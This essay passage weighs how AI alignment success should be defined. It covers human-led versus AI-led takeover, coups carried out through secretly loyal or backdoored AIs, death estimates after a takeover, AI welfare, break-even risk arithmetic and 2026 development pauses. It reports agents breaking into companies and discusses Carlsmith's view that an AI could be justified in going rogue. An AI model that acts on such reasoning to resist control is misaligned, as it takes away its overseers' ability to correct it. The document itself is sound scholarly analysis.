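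This ranking compares the outcomes as if people knew whether the AI was aligned. Suppose a misaligned AI under control is worth 50, an aligned one out of control is worth 80, and a misaligned one out of control is worth nothing. Then giving up control is better only if people are more than 62.5% sure that the AI is aligned, since 0.625 × 80 = 50. The threshold is higher if they could use their control to repair the AI later. Control is therefore also a failsafe in case people are wrong about whether the AI is aligned, which the tests of 2026 could not settle even for much weaker models.

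The table also leaves out whose goals the AI serves. An AI that faithfully carries out a tyrant's plans is aligned by Druzin and colleagues' definition. But they describe the best cell as one where AI promotes human flourishing, which this AI does not do. They ask whose values should count, and say that people will struggle to align machines when they cannot agree among themselves. Still, future 6, in which one selfish ruler commands obedient superintelligence, meets both conditions for the best outcome.

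### How one person could end up in control

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize a state. All three assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like weapons design, hacking and strategy.

In the first, a leader replaces people who might refuse an order with AIs that will obey it. This could happen without an obvious plot if, for example, an army under pressure from a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state before anyone has decided which comes first when the two conflict.

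In the second, AIs are secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company that has replaced most of its staff with AIs could tell those AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually some of them would be running military systems. Researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

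The third way is to keep exclusive access to the most capable AI. A few people with millions of superintelligent assistants could design new weapons without employing anyone who might blow the whistle, or hack the army's existing robots. They might not need to control most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

Forethought thinks AI-enabled coups are a danger whether or not developers learn to align AI. If they do, the new ruler could replace even the allies who helped with the coup, and could have AIs preserve and pursue the ruler's goals far into the future. If they fail without noticing, the coup might work for a while, until the AIs took power for themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters must trust AIs to help them seize power just when they can't easily use other humans to keep those AIs in check.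 Future 6 is therefore also a plausible route to futures 1 and 2, in which rogue AIs rule.

### A human usurper or an AI one

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that if either a person or an AI is going to take over the world, the AI would be less bad. He presents the comparison as a rough research note.

Davidson first compares the average AI with the average human. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still rewards them when nobody is looking. Developers can reward AIs for decent behaviour far more consistently and watch them much more closely. Davidson thought the models of early 2025 were already kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

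But neither the average person nor the average AI would seize control of the world. A takeover suggests that whoever carried it out has worse values than average, and the gap may be larger for an AI, because people know much less about what future AIs will value. Suppose, for illustration, that human values score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and AI values score 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If both follow a bell curve and only those who score below 40 seize power, the average human usurper scores about 35 and the average AI usurper about 22, even though AIs score higher overall.

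Davidson doubts that reality quite matches this example, because whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect the law, property and other people's freedom. Developers might give an AI good goals but fail to teach it restraint. If goals and restraint were unrelated, the AI usurpers in the example would still average 60. Davidson thinks they are somewhat related, so a takeover is also a moderate sign of bad goals.

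Selection also makes human usurpers worse, because the people most willing to take over the world are likely to be callous and self-obsessed. Some humans are sadistic or vengeful, which an AI with merely strange goals would not be. But a ruler with nothing left to fear might become kinder. Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence, since an AI clever enough to take over would probably avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats. This advantage matters little in future 6, where the ruler can ask a superintelligence for advice.

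The weakest part of the case is the inference from how politely chatbots behave now to how future AIs would rule. Davidson grants that later AIs may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for getting things done, and that an AI with the resulting drives might use the future for something almost worthless to humans. The Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026 were reckless in pursuit of a task but showed no sign of malice. The lack of malice fits the claim that AIs are unlikely to be sadistic, but the recklessness is a reason not to trust their good manners. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

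### Whose claims count

Future 6 seems to go wrong because billions of people have a stake in what the ruler's AIs do, and the AIs take no account of them. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has made this kind of problem central to the definition of alignment. *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which he wrote with Geoffrey Keeling, criticises two popular answers to what AI should align with: human intentions, and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", which some developers have used as a target for their models.

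Gabriel and Keeling find both answers incomplete, because neither gives an AI enough guidance when it works in many different settings and affects several parties. For example, an AI told to do what people intend lacks guidance when a landlord and a tenant intend different things. They also think the usual justifications for these answers are of the wrong kind, since principles for AI need a justification the public could accept. They propose that AI should align with principles that come out of fair processes, which doesn't require anyone to discover the true morality first.

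Gabriel says that, on this account, AI systems can be misaligned in ways that people had not fully appreciated. An AI that cheats a third party while negotiating for its user may be doing what the user wants, so it is aligned in Christiano's sense, but it has ignored the claim of the person it cheated. The ruler's AIs in future 6 ignore the claims of nearly everyone on Earth. If success means treating people's claims fairly, future 6 is a failure of alignment and not just a bad use of aligned AI.

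This criterion leads to a much more natural conclusion about tyranny than Carlsmith's does, but it is harder to apply. People who disagree about values may also disagree about which processes are fair, and someone needs enough power to make a tyrant comply with the result. Even a perfectly fair process does not guarantee a valuable future, because people could agree to do something that their descendants would regard as a terrible mistake.

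Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that the risk of moral error is a reason for people to leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that take moral arguments seriously and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The blogger thinks this would be much better than keeping human control or locking in today's values. The proposal applies only to aligned, coherent and well-tested AIs, not rogue ones. But these AIs are especially hard to test, because an AI that is supposed to change its values may end up with values that nobody tested.

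### How many people would survive a takeover

Humans could also lose control without everyone dying. In the Redwood Research notes on deaths from AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. If misaligned AIs take over, he puts the chance of literal human extinction at around 25% and expects about half of the people then alive to die on average. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

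The estimate combines three causes of death. The biggest is industrial expansion, which Greenblatt gives about a 15% chance of causing extinction. AIs that held all the power and had no reason to spare humans would kill them as a by-product of building, for example by boiling the oceans. The takeover itself adds roughly 5%, because killing people may make it easier to win or keep power. AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them, add about 4%. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 26 percentage points to the expected share of people who die.

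Greenblatt's main reason for hope is that sparing humans would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. So even a slight concern for humans, or the hope of a reward for sparing them, might be enough. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to spare humans. He allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, locked in a race with one another, or never get round to such a minor priority. The chance that small motives exist and are enough to prevent mass death from expansion is therefore about 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%. Such motives would do much less to protect people during the takeover, when killing them might be useful to the AIs.

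One reader accepted the structure of the argument but gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little. With 12% in place of 85%, the chance that small motives save people from the expansion falls from 68% to about 10%. The reader argued that so much has to go right for an AI to care about humans for their own sake, and to keep caring once it is superintelligent, that such an AI probably wouldn't take over in the first place. This contradicts Davidson's suggestion that an AI might learn good goals without learning restraint. Much of the disagreement about how bad a takeover would be is about how likely an AI that fails to learn restraint is to also fail to learn good goals.

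Humans may also survive in far less comfort than they enjoy in future 2. An AI that cared very little about people might keep them in a shelter while it destroyed the biosphere, or scan their brains and run them as software. Preserving the whole Earth would take more resources, though Greenblatt thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of the total. So even if an AI treated humans very generously by their own standards, we still wouldn't know what it would do with almost everything else.

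### Whether unaligned AI could make good use of the future

In 2018 Christiano asked when an unaligned AI might still be a good successor to humanity. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a later commentary, explains that he separated this from the question of whether an AI is a moral patient. An AI that wants only paperclips might still be able to suffer, which would give people a reason not to torture it but no reason to let it have the galaxies. Christiano worried that people sympathise too easily with AIs because they picture them as humanity's children. He thought a better comparison was a powerful corporation that is mostly indifferent to people.

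To show that an unaligned successor could be good, Christiano imagined people simulating evolution on a computer until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own. They would check whether its members were "nice" and, if so, give them control of the real world. Nobody would have designed these beings to share human values, but they might well have friendship, curiosity and art. Being nice partly means being willing to hand over one's own world to a nice simulated civilisation rather than run a high risk of extinction. If many civilisations followed this rule, those that could not align their AIs would at least leave their worlds to beings willing to do the same.

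The plan has obvious problems, since the simulated beings might only pretend to be nice and might suffer greatly during the experiment. Christiano still preferred aligned AI, because it lets people think for longer before doing anything irreversible. He regarded a good unaligned successor as a possible Plan B. The thought experiment shows that an unaligned AI is not necessarily worthless. It is much less reassuring about a rogue takeover, because the rogue AI has chosen itself and nobody has checked whether it is nice.

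*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people often think a future controlled by unaligned AIs would be worthless because they picture a stereotype, usually an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Real unaligned AIs might be conscious or create other conscious beings, and the essay finds arguments on both sides about whether they would do so less than aligned AIs. It tentatively concludes that the value of alignment work is very uncertain for someone who cares only about the total welfare in the universe. Alignment work is more clearly worthwhile for anyone who also cares about the people alive now or the survival of the human species.

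A strong reply is that accidental good is likely to be tiny compared with good that someone is trying to bring about. Suppose an AI fills the reachable universe with machines that serve some pointless purpose but happen to be slightly happy, so that each unit of resources yields a thousandth of the good it could have done. The future is then worth 0.1% of the best possible one. An AI that devoted just 1% of its resources to flourishing lives, and used them well, would achieve ten times as much. The AIs' goals therefore matter far more than whether they feel anything. Accidental by-products could also be bad, since an AI that didn't care about suffering might run vast numbers of miserable workers if they were useful.

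This supports Soares's expectation that a misaligned superintelligence would make almost nothing of the universe. But that outcome should be compared with what humans would actually do, and MacAskill expects a surviving humanity to achieve only 5–10% of what is possible. A selfish ruler might achieve far less. The case for human control as a way to get a valuable future is therefore strongest when many people share control and can learn from one another, and weakest when one person has all of it.

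### If the AIs can be wronged

If AIs are themselves moral patients, a world that keeps them under control may contain a huge injustice, even if every human in it is free and happy. Carlsmith points out that his own proposals would then involve a vast number of workers without pay or rights, whom an older elite confines, watches, alters and deletes when convenient. Some of these AIs might be glad to serve, but others might want freedom and resources of their own.

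He thinks that an AI in this position could be justified in going rogue, even by human moral standards. The future might also be better if it did, for instance if it served a dictator whose values were worse than its own. Both possibilities are reasons not to treat every loss of control as a moral failure. They don't show that an actual AI would be right to rebel, because an AI with terrible goals could make the same complaint.

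Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely challenging to align them without mistreating them. They set out ten ways that aligning such a system might wrong it, and developers would have to show they had avoided each one. Saad's summary includes wrongful creation, destruction, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation and confinement. Several of these resemble ordinary safety work. Testers deceive a model when they offer it a fake chance to escape, retraining reshapes its motives, and monitoring involves constantly reading its reasoning.

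AI welfare could be the largest moral question about the outcome because there could be so many AIs. Forethought estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030, companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies. Nobody knows whether any of them would be moral patients. But if even a fraction were, anyone who counted only human welfare would be ignoring a population that might be as large as the human one.

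Carlsmith replies that if people are going to build powerful AI, it is still better, at least in expectation, for them to know how to prevent rogue behaviour. How, when and for what purposes they should use that knowledge is a separate question. He describes his work as a bet that people are better off having this power, and admits that it frightens him. A good argument for his view is that the AIs could benefit too. People can give an AI more freedom if they can make it safe, and will otherwise be tempted to lock it up or never run it.

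The knowledge is hard to separate from its use because people gain it partly by doing the things that may be wrong. Learning how to correct an AI's motives, for example, requires altering some AI's motives. The people who learn this will also stand to lose a lot of cheap labour if they decide that AIs deserve better. Carlsmith says he keeps postponing these questions because loss of control seems more urgent and harder to correct. The point about correction is reasonable as long as humans might one day change their minds, as they did about slavery. It is much weaker in future 6, where only the ruler could have a change of mind.

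### Comfort under rogue AIs against obedience to a tyrant

Futures 2 and 6 show how badly a ruling on control can fit the rest of what people care about:

| | Future 2: rogue AIs rule, and humans live in comfort | Future 6: one selfish ruler commands obedient superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith's definition | Failure | Victory |
| Fair treatment of human claims | Failure | Failure |
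| Lives of people at the time | Good, though without a say | At the ruler's mercy |
| Use of the wider universe | Depends on the AIs' goals, and may be close to worthless | Depends on the ruler's goals, and on what the ruler leaves to others |
| The AIs' own interests | The rulers are free, but may mistreat other AIs | May be those of slaves |
| Who could change course | The AIs | The ruler |

Most people alive at the time would have good reason to prefer future 2, but it is hard to say whether it is better than future 6 in the long run. A selfish ruler might have no use for billions of galaxies and let other people settle them, which would make future 6 far more valuable than it first appears. The ruler might also ask the AIs for moral advice and listen to it. Or the ruler might want trillions of servants to worship them forever. Future 2 is even less specified, because we can infer very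 little about the AIs' other plans from the comfort of a few billion humans.

Loss of control is still a usable definition of failure, since people can apply it without agreeing about what makes a future good. It is also reasonable to assume that losing control usually leads to a bad outcome. Even on Greenblatt's fairly hopeful estimates, a takeover kills about half of humanity on average, and the survivors can't correct whatever the AIs get wrong. Keeping control is a much less reliable sign of a good outcome, because a future under human control could still include tyranny and the mass mistreatment of AIs.

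The difference matters most when a measure against rogue AI also concentrates power. Suppose merging all advanced AI development into one closely guarded project would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 15% but raise the chance of a human takeover from 5% to 12%. Someone who counts only loss of control would see a clear improvement, but someone who thinks the two kinds of takeover are equally bad would see the total risk rise from 25% to 27%. The plan is worth adopting only if a human takeover is less than about 71% (5 ÷ 7) as bad as an AI takeover, and Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover is worse.

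Forethought therefore recommends against centralising AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks. It also recommends that independent experts check models for secret loyalties, that several parties have access to the most capable systems, and that governments ensure no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The loyalty checks might also catch an AI that is secretly loyal to itself.

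## How much benefit to give up for safety

Most people in this debate would prefer safe superintelligence to a permanent ban, and a ban to a disaster. They disagree about when to settle for the ban. Carlsmith wants people to consider giving up or delaying some of the benefits, but does not try to work out how much loss a given amount of safety would justify. The answer depends on how likely disaster is, and on how much worse the safe outcome would be than victory.

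### The break-even risk

Let *V* be the value of victory, *F* the value of failure and *C* the value of a costly non-failure, in which people avoid losing control but give up the main benefits. Building superintelligence is then a gamble that ends in failure with probability *p* and in victory otherwise. Its average value is (1 − *p*)*V* + *pF*, which is higher than *C* only if

*p* < (*V* − *C*) ÷ (*V* − *F*)

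Suppose *V* is 100 and *F* is 0. If *C* is 90, people should gamble only if the risk is below 10%. If *C* is 10, they should gamble at any risk below 90%. Two people who both put the risk at 30% can therefore give opposite advice if only one of them thinks life without superintelligence could be nearly as good as success.

| What someone believes about a permanent ban | *C* | Gamble if the risk is below |
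| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker AI could supply nearly all the benefits | 90 | 10% |
| A happy society around one star would have most of the value there could be | 80 | 20% |
| What counts is how long people now alive will live, which is 40 years with a ban and 1,400 without | 3 | 97% |
| Value grows in step with resources, and people under a ban never leave the solar system | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

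Someone can have a high threshold and still oppose going ahead. Nate Soares has a low *C*, but he wants to wait because he expects a superintelligence made with present methods to kill everyone. Paul Christiano's 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of AI takeover would justify the gamble only if *C* is below 78. His estimate of even odds if developers take the quickest and easiest path would justify it only if *C* is below 50.

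The break-even risk also depends on *V* and *F*. Victory in Carlsmith's sense can include a tyrant ruling with obedient AIs, so a realistic *V* is an average over good and bad victories. If *C* is 40 and that average is 50 instead of 100, the break-even risk falls from 60% to 20%. If *V* is 100 but *F* is 20 instead of 0, because rogue AIs might keep people in comfort, the break-even risk rises from 60% to 75%.

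OpenAI has said that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Here the company only ranks *C* above *F*, as almost everyone does, and the statement doesn't specify how much risk of losing control it would accept.

### Waiting as a third option

People can also build superintelligence later, when they know more about making it safe. Suppose failure is worth nothing, waiting costs a fraction *d* of the value of victory, and safety work in the meantime lowers the risk from *p* to *q*. Waiting is better when

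(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *p*

For example, suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of failure, and a few years of work would halve that risk but lose 5% of the value. Launching now is worth 0.8 times as much as a certain victory. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 times as much, so people should wait. Waiting would still be better if it lost 10% of the value (0.81), but not if it lost 12% (0.792).

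Much of the argument about delay is really about *d*, which can be tiny or large depending on whose lives count.

### Bostrom's two answers

In a 2003 paper called "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) summarizes the earlier paper's conclusion that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. With so long a future, *d* is tiny. If the good part of the future lasts a billion years, a delay of a million years loses a thousandth of it, and would be worth accepting to cut the risk from 20% to 19.9%. In 2013, Bostrom wrote that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström recalls feeling extremely uneasy in 2016 that politicians might take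 that claim literally as a guide to policy, and is even more worried that they might do so with the 2026 paper.

The new paper mostly favours much shorter delays because it considers only people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day. Superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, but if it comes late, many will die before it can help them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines is safe.

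The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and life expectancy would rise to around 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then (1,400 − 40) ÷ 1,400, or 97%. That figure depends heavily on radical life extension. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

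Bostrom then allows for waiting. In this model, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch and one in 1,400 afterwards, and safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after it (0.0007), and *r* is the speed at which the risk falls (about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). At that point, another year of waiting would cost as much expected life as it gained. The starting risk affects how long people wait, but not the risk they should finally accept.

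| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits tend to come at intermediate rates of progress, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it hardly worthwhile. The hardest result to accept is in the top row, where safety improves by only 1% a year and the best policy is to launch at a 69% risk of killing everyone, since most people now alive would die before the odds got much better.

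The model assumes a constant death rate, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. One death in 40 each year fits an average of 40 remaining years only if a 20-year-old is as likely to die as an 80-year-old, but most deaths come late in life. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, not the 2.5% in the model. At the lower rate, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting about 11 years instead of eight months, though somewhat less than 11 years if people's ageing during the wait is included.

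Other refinements matter less. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the basic model gives a wait of 9.4 years. If people care 3% less about each later year, the wait grows to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. If, in addition, extra years are worth less to someone who already has many, it rises to 8.4 years.

The most elaborate versions instead favor building the system quickly and then pausing before launch, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself and use it in the research. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, then 5% for five years and 2% after that. If such a system is five years away and the risk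 starts at 20%, people should pause for about nine months once they have it. If they could also speed up development enough to skip the five-year wait, they should pause for about 16 months, and would still launch almost four years early. This plan relies on developers pausing when their system is most valuable.

### What critics say the model leaves out

Häggström calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and objects that it considers only people alive today, and mostly their wellbeing instead of what they want. He expects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, most would refuse to take the question seriously. He would also require consent, which the paper does not discuss. He admits that needing everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve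 before anyone takes such a risk.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as the world's survival. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, if each earlier generation had cared only about itself, it should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

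Bostrom replied that he would not defend this way of counting as correct or as his overall view. He said it could be one part of a more complicated view, like one party in a parliament. A third participant thought it was close to what most people care about. People spend their money on their living families, and respondents in one survey did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when researchers asked in the plainest way. But people who care mainly about their families may not want to gamble with their children's lives, and children have more to lose from an early catastrophe than the old do. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable should.

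An average doesn't show how the extra years are distributed. A plan certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would call it acceptable. The 97% figure therefore shows what would maximise average life expectancy under the model's assumptions, not what risk anyone may impose on others. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

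Even someone who counts future generations need not wait forever to deploy AGI, since something else might destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against these other dangers. If they have a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least roughly 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent, though far below 97%, could be a rational gamble for humanity.

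### Rivals and the alignment tax

These calculations assume that a safe outcome lasts. Suppose a ban is worth 90 while it holds, but has a one in five chance of collapsing into disaster. Its average value is then 0.8 × 90 = 72, and the break-even risk rises from 10% to 28%. If a collapse only returns people to the original gamble, with a 30% risk, the ban is worth 86 and the break-even risk is 14%. Someone who favors a ban in principle can therefore reasonably oppose one that is likely to fail badly.

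The waiting formula also applies to safety measures short of a ban, with the alignment tax, or what is given up for safety, in place of *d*. Measures that give up a tenth of the benefits are worth having if they cut the risk from 30% to below about 22%. But a developer who adopts such measures alone bears the whole loss and controls only part of the risk. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 23%. If one of them cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls only to about 19%.

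Carlsmith distinguishes the tax on creating a safe AI from the tax on using it. A developer who is ahead can absorb the creation tax by giving up some of its lead. The usage tax recurs with every task, which gives customers a lasting reason to prefer a less careful rival.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how, each week that one company holds back, its competitors can win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a letter that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone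 down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but not for a slowdown yet.

### Six weeks at one company

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to better protect its models against theft. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and will wait 14 days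 before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day, so investors do not seem to have considered it ruinous.

The delay is much smaller for the world as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the time Anthropic gave up. This is probably because other companies keep training, so the first dangerous system is built at almost the same time.

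The delay could still be worthwhile. Even if superintelligence could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a delay of two or three days would lead to at most about 510,000 deaths, or 0.006% of the world's population. By Bostrom's way of counting, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of killing everyone by more than about 0.006 percentage points. Six weeks of extra safety work on a leading model might well do that. But the work does little to reduce the risk from other companies' models, and a delay that short gives everyone else almost no time to prepare.

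Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about earlier temporary slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the whole frontier needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, and that companies must use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place.

### Longer pauses

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, though this also means it cannot last long. A government can impose a longer moratorium, but an exemption for national security might push the work into the military, with less public oversight. An international ban could last longest, but it would also be the most likely to become permanent, and enforcing it might require a frightening amount of control.

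Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. In the break-even formula, these are claims that *C* would not last, that *C* is low compared with *V*, and that *p* is small. Only the first depends on who joins the pause, so Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. Mowshowitz presumes the answer is no, and finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident that AI can be safe.

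Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project would have America pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

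People also disagree about how much America could slow down on its own. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already tested. If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. But delaying releases does not slow the development of capabilities inside American companies. Limits on computing power or on AI-run research would, and ChinaTalk expects them to use up part of the lead, though probably not all of it. A modest American slowdown therefore looks safer than many people assume, but the lead does not provide the many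 years that Lifland wants.

A global slowdown or pause would require governments to agree and then check on one another. Anthropic has suggested a mechanism for this, loosely modelled on treaties about nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that, in the company's view, all the leading developers would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Even a pause that everyone respected could cause trouble later if chips and algorithms kept improving, because developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between.

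The AI Futures Project has nonetheless published a plan of this kind, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Semafor's *View* likens parts of it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put politics and greed aside. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord is more hopeful that America and China could agree not to build superintelligence. He thinks sceptics of a deal assume that the danger will stay abstract, whereas people close to the threshold will be able to see what existing systems can do. OpenAI's response after its agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was a small sign of this. It paused its own training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world might have to pace AI development, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Ord's reasoning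 is weaker if progress is sudden, because the warning might come too late to negotiate anything.

A pause could also last too long. Bostrom compares this to someone who decides to swim but keeps putting it off after reaching the cold water. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait another few decades, each new group may postpone the launch again. Anyone who counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe should therefore count a never-ending pause as a failure.

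### Benefits without superintelligence

People would lose less by waiting if they could get more from weaker AI. 80,000 Hours argues that today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy, and that people could go on using them during a pause. Semafor's columnist likewise thinks that current systems are enough for years of innovation and growth, given more data centres to run them. If they are right, *C* is higher and *d* is lower than in a world without AI, and both differences strengthen the case for caution.

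Medicine matters most in Bostrom's model because deaths during the wait are almost its only reason to hurry. Suppose a system is ready to launch with an 80% risk of catastrophe, and the best pause is about six years. If medicine had already cut death rates to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years. He thinks such a rapid fall is unlikely, since most new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach people all over the world.
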